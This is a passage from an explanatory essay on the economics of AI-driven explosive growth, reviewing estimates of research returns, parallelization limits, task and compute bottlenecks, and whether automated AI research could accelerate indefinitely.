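Erdil and Barnett reply that AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as researchers, so better software alone would soon run into a shortage of chips. They also argue that whole research jobs are harder to automate than they look. The US government lists 14 main tasks for medical scientists, and Erdil and Barnett judge that reasoning alone is enough for only six of them, including just one of the five most important. The rest require skills such as handling tissue samples or directing a long study. They argue that by the time AI could do all of these tasks, it would already be doing most ordinary jobs. The argument is persuasive for medicine,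 but less so for AI software, where nearly all the work already takes place on computers.

How much warning people got would depend on what AI automated first. If it automated ordinary work first, many workers would lose their jobs well before growth exploded, and everyone would notice. Trammell and Korinek point out that if AI automated its own research first, economic data might show very little sign of the explosion beforehand. Erdil and Besiroglu expect ordinary work to be automated first. According to the description of *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a podcast interview, they don't find an intelligence explosion plausible and expect the most advanced AI no earlier than 2045, but they think the economy will then double every year or two. By the time of the interview they had founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in this view.

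Epoch AI's model *GATE* (2025) simulates how broad automation might unfold. In the model, investment buys chips and pays for research on chips and software. The resulting effective compute goes into training larger AI systems, which can do more kinds of tasks, or into running more copies of existing ones. Automation then raises output, part of which pays for the next round of investment. Users can change the assumptions, for example by making tasks harder to substitute or letting workers who lose their jobs leave the labour force. The model also includes the rising cost of expanding chip production quickly, and the limits set by energy and the heat computers give off.

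*GATE* can't settle whether research or ordinary work matters more, because it leaves out AI's effect on research outside chips and software. Epoch AI's economists omitted this effect partly because it would often make future consumption infinite, which their method of calculating the best investment plan can't handle. They acknowledge that the omission may make the model's growth estimates much too low. The estimates may also be too high in other respects, because the model assumes that training data never runs short and that a single planner coordinates all investment. The model is also a poor guide to what happens after full automation, since training larger systems then has no further value in it.

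### Energy, materials, factories and law

Erdil and Besiroglu answer nine objections to explosive growth, including several about physical limits. They calculate that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use, and that only 1.5% of habitable land is built up. If the economy grew 30% a year and used resources no more efficiently than now, it would cover all the habitable land after about 16 years and need all the sunlight after about 26. These limits would therefore end explosive growth, but only after well over a decade.

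Minerals are similar. Trammell and Korinek note that the rare-earth metals in electronic equipment occur at low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so the supply depends mostly on the energy available to mine and refine them. If resources did become scarce, their share of income would rise. With production and research fully automated and a β of 3.1, that share would have to exceed about 32% before growth stopped accelerating.

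It is harder to say how quickly people could build the equipment to use these resources. The best precedent that Erdil and Besiroglu offer is China, which grew about 10% a year for long periods and 15% at its fastest. They argue that doubling the faster rate is plausible when AI can help with the building. They also calculate that delays in investment wouldn't prevent explosive growth if the world's stock of capital could expand by 30% a year. The main dispute is whether it could. Robots that build factories and more robots would make such a pace possible, but without them, the construction of power plants and chip factories could easily keep growth below 30%.

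Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions, growth would still accelerate even though people might also save less as they became richer. As machines become more productive, the return on saving rises so fast that people would keep investing enough to sustain the acceleration, unless their willingness to postpone consumption fell sharply as they got richer.

Regulation could slow growth by limiting the training of large AI systems, restricting the data that developers may use or reserving some work for people. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Governments that restricted AI would give up enormous wealth and perhaps military power, and the restrictions would become harder to enforce as better software and chips made powerful AI cheaper to train. They expect regulation to work like nuclear arms control, which slowed the spread of weapons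 but didn't stop it. They also cite England, which for decades banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of industrial machinery. Smugglers got both out anyway, and England dropped the bans in the 1840s.

The English case is a weak parallel. England tried to keep a useful technology from its rivals while using it freely at home, whereas an AI law would restrict a country's own use. Such a law could also have a large effect without stopping AI development. If it required hospitals, courts and schools to keep people in charge, the tasks those people oversaw would become weak links.

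Erdil and Besiroglu give figures for a similar case, in which AI is too unreliable to work without human supervision. If a quarter of tasks still needed people and σ were one third, machines that did everything else perfectly would raise output only eightfold. If that gain took more than about eight years, growth would average less than 30% a year. They consider these numbers pessimistic. They rate each of the nine objections as unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth, but the small chances add up. They conclude that explosive growth is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all human work this century.

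## How quickly research yields less

The forecasts in the last section depend heavily on β, which measures how fast discoveries get harder. For example, raising β for software from 1 to 1.25 delayed the simulated explosion by about 25 years. Economists can't observe β directly, so they infer it from past research, nearly all of which was done by people.

The forecasts also depend on λ, which is lower when researchers duplicate more of one another's work. The ratio β/λ determines how much a technology eventually improves with extra research, and for a given ratio, λ affects how soon. Suppose software efficiency triples every year, and laboratories suddenly get 100 times as much research input and keep that advantage. If β and λ are equal, software eventually becomes 100 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. After the first year, it is 67 times as efficient if both are 1, but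 only 23 times if both are 0.5.

### How economists infer β

In steady growth, technology grows at λ/β times the rate of research input. Rearranging gives

β/λ = growth rate of research input ÷ growth rate of productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, applied this reasoning to the US economy and to several products and industries. They assumed λ = 1, so their ratio equals β.

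"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research input by dividing research spending by the average earnings of men with a college degree, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Spending on laboratory equipment therefore counts as extra researchers, and less able recruits count for less because they earn less.

Their best-known case is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a steady 35% a year. By 2014 the industry was using 18 times as much research as in 1971 to keep up that pace, an increase of 6.8% a year. Dividing 6.8 by 35 gives a β of about 0.2, so each doubling raises the research needed for the next by about 15%.

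The estimate of β depends little on which research spending is counted. In their 2017 draft, Bloom and colleagues report that the industry's research grew between 8-fold and 26-fold, depending on the measure, which corresponds to a β of 0.14 to 0.22. Intel's own research grew 347-fold, which would imply a β of 0.39, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the rise of one firm.

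The estimate of β also depends on how progress is measured. The figure of 0.2 is based on transistors per chip, whereas the explosion condition uses performance per dollar. If performance per dollar doubles every two and a half years, the same research growth gives a β of about 0.25, which raises the share of work that AI would have to take over for an explosion from 13% to 15%.

In the US economy as a whole, research input has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while annual TFP growth has fallen by almost half. Growth per researcher has therefore dropped by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year. At that rate, the country has to double its research input every 13 years to keep growth constant. The published estimate of β is 3.1, compared with 3.4 in the 2017 draft.

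Growth per researcher has fallen faster in chips than in the whole economy, but the β for chips is lower because the industry made much more progress.

β varies widely in other cases. For corn, it is 4.5 or 7.2, depending on which research is counted. For cotton, one of the two measures gives −0.9, meaning that research became more productive. Data on listed US companies give values between 0.9 and 1.8. A single β for "all other technology", as in the explosion condition, is therefore a rough average of very different fields.

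### How firm the figure of 3.1 is

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, reanalysed the same US data with a statistical model that allows for random ups and downs in productivity. In their best fit, β/λ is about 4.1. Simply dividing research growth (5.15%) by TFP growth (1.41%) gives 3.7.

Using 4.1 instead of 3.1 noticeably lowers the growth forecasts. With λ = 1 and population growth of 1%, full automation of research would support long-run TFP growth of 0.70% a year at 3.1 and 0.41% at 4.1.

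A more basic problem is that research and productivity rose together so smoothly. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of data contain about as much information as three independent observations. They couldn't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that measured research had no effect on productivity. An input that climbs steadily for decades gives little indication of what would happen if that trend changed, so this result isn't evidence that research is useless. But the data alone can't justify the estimate of 3.1, which also depends on the assumption that research drives productivity. Most growth economists accept that assumption for other reasons.

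Choosing the right measure of research is hard too. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but gave up because they couldn't work out which research to count. Electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to the fall.

Estimates of λ are no firmer. One review that Erdil and colleagues cite finds fairly strong diminishing returns to doing more research at once, and Bloom and colleagues say there is no consensus on the value. They also expect λ to be lower for a sudden increase than for a gradual one, because a gradual increase gives people time to spread out over different problems. AI could multiply research input within a few years, so the lower value probably applies.

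### Are ideas harder to find, or harder to use?

All these estimates treat productivity growth as a measure of new ideas. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, separate the two. They linked US census records of private firms to patents from 1977 to 2021 and looked for four signs that ideas were getting harder to find or to use. They found little evidence of any:

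- Patents per dollar of research rose. They fell among listed companies, the group that much earlier work relied on, but rose even there after adjusting for quality.
- When a firm spent 10% more on research, its patents rose by about 2.6% at the start of the period and 4.8% by the 2010s.
- After allowing for research input, the average number of patents per firm declined steadily in only 2 of 18 versions of the analysis.
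- Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link didn't weaken.

What did weaken was the growth that firms had in common, whatever their patents. After about 2002, these common factors held growth down.

Much of the conflict with the earlier paper comes from two meanings of "harder to find". Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a given percentage improvement in productivity, so ideas get harder to find whenever β is above 0. A constant number of patents per research dollar corresponds to a β of 1, because the same number of new patents is a shrinking percentage of a growing stock. A rising number suggests a β below 1. β would be 0 only if patents per dollar rose as fast as the stock of patents.

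A given percentage increase in patents may also bring a smaller percentage increase in productivity. If 1% more patents raise TFP by 0.32%, a β of 1 for patents is equivalent to a β of 3.1 for TFP. Both sets of findings could then be right, and the case for a high β for the whole economy would still hold.

The common drag on growth is a more serious challenge, because Bloom and colleagues' method counts it as a fall in research productivity. But correcting for it has a limited effect. Even if other factors had taken half a percentage point off TFP growth every year since 1948, simple division would give a β/λ of 2.7 instead of 3.7.

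Patent counts also call for caution because patents cover only some ideas, and changes in the law can alter how many firms apply for. Fort and colleagues respond that a decline in patent quality should have weakened the link between patents and growth. That is a fair reply for patented ideas, but it can't show what happened to unpatented ones. They also suggest that part of the drag may come from firms benefiting less from one another's ideas. If so, ideas are still yielding less for the economy, even though each inventor does as well as before.

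The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* draws the lesson that millions of AI researchers might not produce a boom if the obstacle is what happens to ideas after they are produced. Possible obstacles include slower spread of methods from leading firms to others, fewer start-ups as the labour force grows more slowly, and large firms that use political connections to hold off competitors. The essay isn't independent support, since Goldschlag, one of the paper's authors, works at the think tank. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* similarly suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

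The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If β is high, AI has to supply ever more research to sustain growth. If something else is slowing growth, each new idea is easier to find than the estimate of 3.1 implies, but automating laboratories wouldn't by itself bring those ideas into use.

### Chess engines and language models

The β for software matters more to an explosion driven by AI software than the β for the whole economy, but there is less evidence on it. The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Researchers can use its playing strength to work out how much less computing power each version needs to match an older one, and its developers log the number of tests they run each day. Erdil and colleagues use the records for 2013 to 2024 to estimate a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, so β is about 1.2 times λ.

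Dividing the annual growth in testing (23%) by the annual growth in Stockfish's efficiency (55%) would have given a very different answer, 0.42. But this method assumes steady growth, and Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020, when its developers added a neural network.

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress and a count of people who published papers. The table converts their results to β/λ, so values below 1 favour acceleration.

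| Software | β/λ | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 1.2 | about 0.9–1.7 |
| Image recognition and other computer vision | 0.70 | 0.41–1.2 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 0.63 | 0.27–2.2 |
| Logic-problem solvers | 0.28 | 0.14–0.78 |
| Linear programming (planning under constraints) | 0.93 | 0.32–4.1 |

Most of the central values are below 1, but only the range for logic-problem solvers lies entirely below 1. The only central value above 1 is for chess, which has the best data.

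Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made estimates for language models. When they measured research input by the number of published papers, the whole 90% range pointed to acceleration. They then measured it by OpenAI's resources after November 2022. The company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold. With computing weighted at two thirds, roughly its share of research costs, research input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew threefold a year, so β/λ comes to 1.05.

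Counting only staff would give 0.77, so whether the estimate is above or below 1 depends on whether computing power counts as a research input. If AI multiplied the number of researchers while computing power for experiments stayed fixed, only a third of the input would grow. In Ho and Whitfill's simple version of this case, the returns to research fall by a factor of three, equivalent to raising β/λ from 1.05 to about 3. The next section discusses how real this limit is.

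They also give a reason why β/λ may be below 1.05 rather than above it. OpenAI builds on ideas from universities, where research has probably grown more slowly, so true research growth may be less than 3.2-fold.

Software progress is at least as hard to measure as research input. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year for small models to 3.5-fold a year when all kinds of improvement are counted. With the same growth in research input, β/λ would be 2.8 at the lowest estimate and 0.92 at the highest.

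Progress has also been uneven. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the move to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounts for 72% of the measured gain at the scale of 2023. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The gains also depend on scale. One widely used estimate is that software progress over a decade was 22,000-fold, but for very small models it may have been only 20-fold. Some of the apparent software gains may therefore have depended on having more chips, and AI working with a fixed number of chips might not match the past rate of progress.

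Existing estimates also measure the computing power needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a laboratory can employ depends on the computing power needed to run each one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether research reduces the two at similar rates. Neither measure includes how much more a cleverer AI researcher can do, so the true returns to research could be higher.

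### What the range means for dates

Suppose AI does all software research on a fixed number of chips, and software efficiency at first triples every year. The table gives the time until efficiency becomes infinite in the model.

| β/λ | λ = 1 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 years | 4.6 years |
| 0.7 | 3.0 years | 7.6 years |
| 0.8 | 4.6 years | 11 years |
| 0.9 | 9.1 years | 23 years |
| 1 | never (keeps tripling) | never (keeps tripling) |
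| 1.2 | never (slows down) | never (slows down) |

The ratio determines whether progress explodes, and a lower λ delays the explosion. *GATE*, Epoch AI's model of broad automation, uses a λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.32 for software, the values behind the 11-year entry. A forecaster who used the same ratio but a λ of 1 would expect the explosion in less than half that time.

Whether the ratio is above or below 1 matters less over a few years, however, than in the long run. With a ratio of 1.2 and λ = 1, software would become about 40 times as efficient in five years, compared with 243 times if its efficiency kept tripling every year. Even a 40-fold gain could transform the AI industry without an explosion.

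### How much research can happen at once

Even when λ is low, research can reach any speed with enough researchers. With λ = 0.4, a laboratory could make progress 100 times as fast by using 100,000 times as many researchers. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this can't be right. A robot factory couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many of today's engineers joined the team. They would have to find improvements, install them, test them and then start again.

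Trammell, who now heads economics at Epoch AI, therefore adds a ceiling on how much research people or machines can usefully do at once with existing tools and methods. Any research beyond it is wasted. Better tools raise the ceiling. For example, an accurate simulation of the factory would let engineers test many changes side by side. He thinks the ceiling has rarely mattered so far because researchers were scarce. If so, historical estimates of β and λ are of little use for locating it.

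He distinguishes three cases:

1. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research input, the usual forecasts hold.
2. If it rises more slowly than research input but faster than the technological frontier, progress still explodes, but later.
3. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

The calculation above gives rough dates for these cases. If β = 0.8, λ = 1 and laboratories are already at the ceiling, each 10% gain in software efficiency lets the same chips run 10% more AI researchers, but keeping up the same pace of progress takes about 8% more research. If the ceiling also rises by 10% with each such gain, software efficiency becomes infinite after 4.6 years. If the ceiling rises by 9%, that takes 9.1 years, and if it rises by 8%, efficiency keeps tripling every year. A small difference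 in how quickly laboratories learn to coordinate more researchers could therefore matter as much as the dispute over β.

One reason for the ceiling is that experiments take time. More chips allow more experiments to run at once, but some steps in each training run have to wait for earlier ones. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that if each round of improvement takes some minimum time, nothing can become infinite in finite time, however large the gain per round. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) proves a similar result for any fixed delay between a discovery and its use in research.

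But growth can be extremely fast without ever becoming infinite. Ord describes an old model in which AI researchers double the speed of computers, and therefore their own speed, in two years, then in one year, then in six months. Their speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, the model follows the same path for almost the whole four years, then settles at 12 doublings a year, or about 4,000-fold annual growth. That limit would make little difference to anyone living through those four years, but a minimum of a year or more would matter a great deal.

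The other reason for the ceiling is coordination, which AI may handle better than people. New copies of a model can start with the same knowledge as the old ones, without years of education. They can share code and experimental records directly, and they presumably won't leave to found a rival company. Trammell expects the switch from human to AI researchers to cause a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work together.

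Today, copies of the same AI model also tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens them as a team. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, though AI teams are far less varied now.

Nobody has measured how fast the ceiling rises, but Trammell proposes an experiment that could help. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same task and deadline, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, cheaper to train. They would look for the point at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work, then improve the agents' coordination tools and see how far that point moves. Because the task and time are fixed, researchers could distinguish the limits on simultaneous research from the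 growing difficulty of later discoveries.

The experiment is well worth running, but small models train quickly, while the largest take months to train. A team of agents could try many ideas in sequence on NanoGPT in the time one full-scale test would take. The results would therefore be more informative about coordination than about waiting for experiments, and could make the ceiling for frontier AI look higher than it is.

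## How far unautomated tasks hold research back

AI researchers may be unable to do some parts of research, however many of them can usefully work together. A company with a million AI chemists would still need people to run its clinical trials. Most of the growth formulas in earlier sections leave out this problem by setting σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, to 1. At that value, slow tasks put no upper limit on how much progress in the other tasks can speed up research.

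### The speed limit in a research budget

Benjamin Jones models research as a large number of tasks, each done by people or by machines. The machines include AI, microscopes, centrifuges, telescopes and particle accelerators. A laboratory divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make the fastest progress. How much AI speeds up the work depends on the share of tasks it can do, how well it does them for the money, and how essential the other tasks are.

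He measures how essential tasks are with a parameter θ (theta), which converts to the σ of earlier sections by σ = 1/(1−θ). In his main case, θ = −1, so σ = 0.5.

The effect of a small improvement in machines depends only on their share of the research budget. In US and OECD figures, spending other than wages makes up about a third of research costs, so making machines 1% better speeds up research by about a third of a percent. Larger improvements bring diminishing gains. With σ = 0.5, making all machines twice as good speeds up research by 23%, and doubling their quality again adds only 17%.

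If machines become infinitely good at their tasks, the result depends on how much of the budget goes to everything else. Let u be the share of today's research budget that pays for tasks the perfect machines don't do. His formula then reduces to

speed-up = (1/u)^(1/(1−σ))

Today u is two thirds, so at σ = 0.5, even perfect machines in the tasks that machines already do would speed up research only to a limit of (3/2)², or 2.25, times its current rate. If AI also takes over a quarter of the tasks that people do now, u falls to a half and the limit rises to 4 times. If it takes over 90% of them, u falls to one fifteenth and the limit rises to 225 times.

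| Share of people's research tasks that AI takes over | u | Limit at σ = 0 | Limit at σ = 0.5 | Limit at σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.4 |
| 25% | 50% | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 50% | 33% | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 75% | 17% | 6 | 36 | 216 |
| 90% | 7% | 15 | 225 | 3,375 |

Benjamin Jones calls AI transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast, roughly the acceleration that came with the Industrial Revolution. At σ = 0.5, this requires u to fall to 32%. People's tasks take up 67% of the budget today, so AI has to take over slightly more than half of them. If it takes over exactly half, even infinitely good machines make research only nine times as fast. AI would have to take over about 30% of people's tasks at σ = 0.67 and 85% at σ = 0.

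Once AI passes the threshold, wider automation quickly reduces how good the machines have to be. Benjamin Jones assumes that machines already do half of all research tasks. At σ = 0.5, a tenfold speed-up would require machines more than 100 times as good as today's if AI took over 60% of people's tasks, but only about 11 times as good if it took over 80%. Wider automation also achieves little if the machines don't improve. If machines took over every research task but were on average no better than those in use now, research would run just 2.25 times as fast.

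These limits are generous because they assume that every machine in the laboratory becomes perfect. AI can't do the work of a particle accelerator or supply its electricity. If only the machines that account for half of today's machine spending become perfect, the gain without further automation is 1.44-fold instead of 2.25-fold. The effect is much larger when most human tasks are automated. With 90% of them automated, u is 23% instead of 7%, and the limit falls from 225 to 18. Under this assumption, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over 78% of people's tasks.

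The limits therefore differ greatly between fields. In pure mathematics or software design, nearly all the work is thinking, so u could become very small. In drug development and particle physics, much of the budget goes to experiments, so even a superhuman theorist might speed up the field only modestly.

Slow fields can also hold back the whole economy. Suppose research makes technology improve ten times as fast in industries that account for half of all spending, and no faster in the rest. TFP at first grows 5.5 times as fast. But if the two halves are complements, spending shifts towards the slow half and growth falls back towards its old rate. Benjamin Jones calls this a double bottleneck, because essential tasks limit research in each field and slow fields then limit the economy.

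All these figures describe the initial speed-up, which fades as ideas get harder to find. With β = 3.1 and λ = 1, research that stayed ten times as productive would eventually leave TFP a little over twice as high as it would otherwise be.

### Why a research budget stretches further than the economy

If machines become perfect at a third of the economy's tasks, Jones and Tonetti's weak-links formula gives 1.5 times the output at σ = 0.5. Benjamin Jones gets 2.25 times with the same share and σ. The results differ because the two calculations treat the money no longer needed for the automated tasks differently.

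1. Perfect machines do their third of the work for nothing. If the laboratory keeps the same staff on the remaining tasks, research runs 1.5 times as fast.
2. The laboratory can now spend the machines' third of the budget on researchers. It hires 50% more of them, which raises the pace by another factor of 1.5.

Jones and Tonetti's formula stops after step 1 because it holds the resources in the remaining tasks fixed.

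Step 2 is realistic for one laboratory, which can hire at the going wage. It is less realistic for all laboratories at once, because training a new researcher takes years. If they all tried to use the savings to hire, much of the money would go into higher salaries, and the speed-up would at first be closer to 1.5 than to 2.25.

The larger figures depend even more on moving people to the remaining tasks. With 90% of human tasks automated, the limit of 225 is 15 × 15. One factor of 15 comes from perfect machines, and the other comes from putting 15 times as many resources into the few tasks that remain. Programmers whose work AI took over would have to be as good at running clinical trials as the people who already run them. If neither people nor money moved, the limit would be 15.

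### How essential are the remaining tasks?

The main direct evidence on θ comes from *Decoding Team and Individual Impact in Science and Invention*, by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones (2019). They estimated how team members' contributions combine in the team's output in each of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. According to Benjamin Jones's summary of the results, θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field.

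This makes a σ below 1 a reasonable starting point for research, but it doesn't show that the value for AI is 0.5. The estimates are based on differences between people rather than machines. A weak colleague can make a paper worse because the team can't easily work around him, whereas a laboratory with very cheap AI can plan its whole programme around the tasks that AI does well.

Benjamin Jones also cites Amdahl's law, a rule in computer science for how much faster a program runs when some of its steps speed up. If a third of the running time goes to steps that become instantaneous, the program finishes in two thirds of the time, so it is 1.5 times as fast. The law counts the time that the fast steps free up, just as Jones's budget formula counts the money freed up. In that formula, a 1.5-fold gain corresponds to σ = 0, the first column of limits in the table, although Jones treats it as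 a case of θ = −1. If research tasks come in fixed proportions, like the steps of a program, automating 90% of people's tasks speeds up research at most 15 times.

History offers some support for strong bottlenecks. In her discussion of the paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall points to particle physics, where computers transformed important tasks but people still do a large share of the work. New instruments can also create new tasks for people, such as deciding what to do with far more data. These examples count against a σ of 1 or more, but we can't tell from them whether σ is 0.3 or 0.6, a difference that greatly changes the results in the table.

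Benjamin Jones proposes measuring σ by experiment. Researchers would list the tasks in a real project, vary how much human or AI effort goes into each and record how the result changes. PaperBench, a test of whether AI can replicate machine-learning papers, already provides such a list by dividing 20 papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. An ordinary benchmark score is less useful because it averages right and wrong answers, as if success on one question made up for failure on another, whereas a rocket that is 95% right can still fail.

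### Can AI researchers make up for scarce chips?

In AI research, the most obvious bottleneck is computing power for experiments. If AI multiplied the number of researchers while the number of chips stayed the same, the effect would depend on σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out the conditions under which software progress could then keep accelerating.

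| σ between researchers and computing power | Condition for lasting acceleration |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | β/λ below 1 |
| Exactly 1 | β/λ below the weight of researchers in research, about a third |
| Below 1 | β below 0, so that ideas get easier to find |

The estimates of β/λ for software in the last section ranged from about 0.3 to 1.2, so lasting acceleration is possible in the first row, unlikely in the second and very unlikely in the third. In the third row, it would require the opposite of what nearly all research fields have experienced.

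Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI companies responded as computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If researchers and computing power are good substitutes, the companies should have started using far more computing power per employee. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 yearly observations. Each 1% rise in pay relative to the price of computing went with a 2.6% rise in computing power per employee. This implies a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make researchers and computing power strong substitutes.

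Whitfill and Wu then accounted for increasing model size. A near-full-scale experiment needs far more computing power for a large model than for a small one, so a laboratory may add chips each year without running more of these experiments. When they counted near-full-scale experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

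Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on computing power for research, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training. The results don't depend on the size of that fraction, but they would be different if it changed from year to year. The assumption especially weakens the estimate near zero, because it means that the number of full-scale experiments never changed. It also puts the same training data on both sides of the equation, where they explain most of the variation whatever the true σ is.

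The estimate of 2.58 has a different weakness. Allowing for the size of models changed the result completely, which shouldn't have happened if raw computing power were the right measure. The estimate also falls to 0.89 in one of Whitfill and Wu's checks, which calculates the price of computing differently. They describe their checks as giving similar results, but a value below 1 would make computing power and researchers complements rather than substitutes.

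The limit also depends on how far σ is below 1. Suppose computing power accounts for two thirds of research costs and its supply is fixed. With λ = 1, unlimited AI researchers would speed up software research by at most 1.5 times if σ is 0.5, but by roughly 30 times if σ is 0.89. In the second case, progress could accelerate greatly before a shortage of chips stopped it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as arguing that the strength of the complementarity determines how long a software-driven acceleration could last, and as saying that it knew of no good estimate.

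In an online discussion of the paper, Whitfill agreed that σ might fall over time, in which case progress could accelerate for a while and then fizzle out once σ dropped below 1.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes mixed evidence on whether small experiments can replace large ones. Small tests may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small tests, and AI might help them extrapolate better. If extrapolation improves as fast as models grow, laboratories won't need ever larger experiments, and the estimate near zero will be too pessimistic.

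*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu helped to write, calls their estimates inconclusive and suggests better ways to measure σ. AI companies could randomly give some teams more staff and others more computing power. To save money, they could vary AI labour instead of human labour, or ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The managers' guesses would be imprecise, but they could help show whether σ is nearer to 0 or to 2.6.

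### Two conditions for lasting acceleration

Even with enough computing power for experiments, people may still have to do some research tasks. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI progress could then sustain its own acceleration if the number of human researchers and the number of chips for running AI researchers were both fixed.

Most earlier models count research effort in interchangeable units, so in them enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of AI progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing power does on the tasks AI has already taken over. If AI gets better at a task it could already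 do, that counts as efficiency.

Gains in AI's efficiency and gains in its capability can't replace each other. If AI only becomes more efficient, it can do far more work on the automated tasks, but the tasks left to humans still limit research. If AI only becomes more capable, the same number of automated researchers has to cover more tasks, so less work goes into each one.

The formal conditions use two new parameters, η and μ. When AI technology improves by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks left to people shrinks by μ%.

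1. Chips that are η% more productive supply η% more AI research.
2. When people's share of tasks shrinks by μ%, the most research that the human tasks allow rises by μ/(1−σ)%. The power is the same as in Benjamin Jones's formula, because people again move to the tasks that remain.
3. In the long run, research effort grows at the slower of these two rates. Progress accelerates only if λ times that rate is greater than β.

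Both of these inequalities must therefore hold:

λ × η > β

λ × μ/(1−σ) > β

Nobody can observe η and μ directly. In steady growth, however, β times the growth of technology equals λ times the growth of research input. Tadepalli uses this to turn the conditions into two ratios, both of which must be above 1:

efficiency returns = growth of AI efficiency ÷ growth of research input

capability returns = rate at which people's share of tasks shrinks ÷ ((1−σ) × growth of research input)

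He measures research input by the number of staff at leading AI companies, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The number of AI workers that the same chips can run has grown about 2.5-fold a year, based on the average of four estimates. Dividing the logarithm of the second growth factor by the logarithm of the first gives efficiency returns of 1.07, so each doubling of cumulative research slightly more than doubles efficiency.

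To estimate capability returns, Tadepalli starts with METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI completes successfully in half of its attempts. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. He then estimates how working hours divide between short and long tasks. On his figures, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work still left to people. Using σ = 0.61, he gets capability returns of 3.45.

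| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with a different set of plausible inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them. In another 37%, only capability improved fast enough, and in 7% only efficiency did. He warns against reading 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the simulations reflect the spread of published estimates and how he chose to weight them.

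Acceleration can be slow even when both conditions hold. With efficiency returns of 1.07, λ = 1 and efficiency growing at its recent pace, a simplified version of the model takes about 17 years to reach infinity.

### How much weight the two estimates can bear

The capability estimate is weakly supported. It implies that better software alone removes about 69% of people's remaining research tasks each year. That is well above the 9–12% or so a year that Davidson and colleagues' condition required. Jones and Tonetti's estimate for past automation in the whole economy is 1.7%.

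Tadepalli estimated how work divides between short and long tasks using 96 of METR's test tasks, only 15 of which take people longer than four hours. The mix of task lengths reflects how METR built its test, not how AI researchers spend their time. When he includes all tasks longer than one hour in the fit, the share of remaining work that each doubling automates falls from 60% to 30%, and capability returns fall to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which real research often lacks.

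Data from Anthropic also suggest a lower number. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that AI did 1% of the company's research and development work on its own in March 2026, with people giving only general oversight, and 26% by August. If people's share of the work kept shrinking at that pace, and software again received 46% of the credit, capability returns would be just under 1. Five months of data from one company are too little to be sure, and the pace may well be rising.

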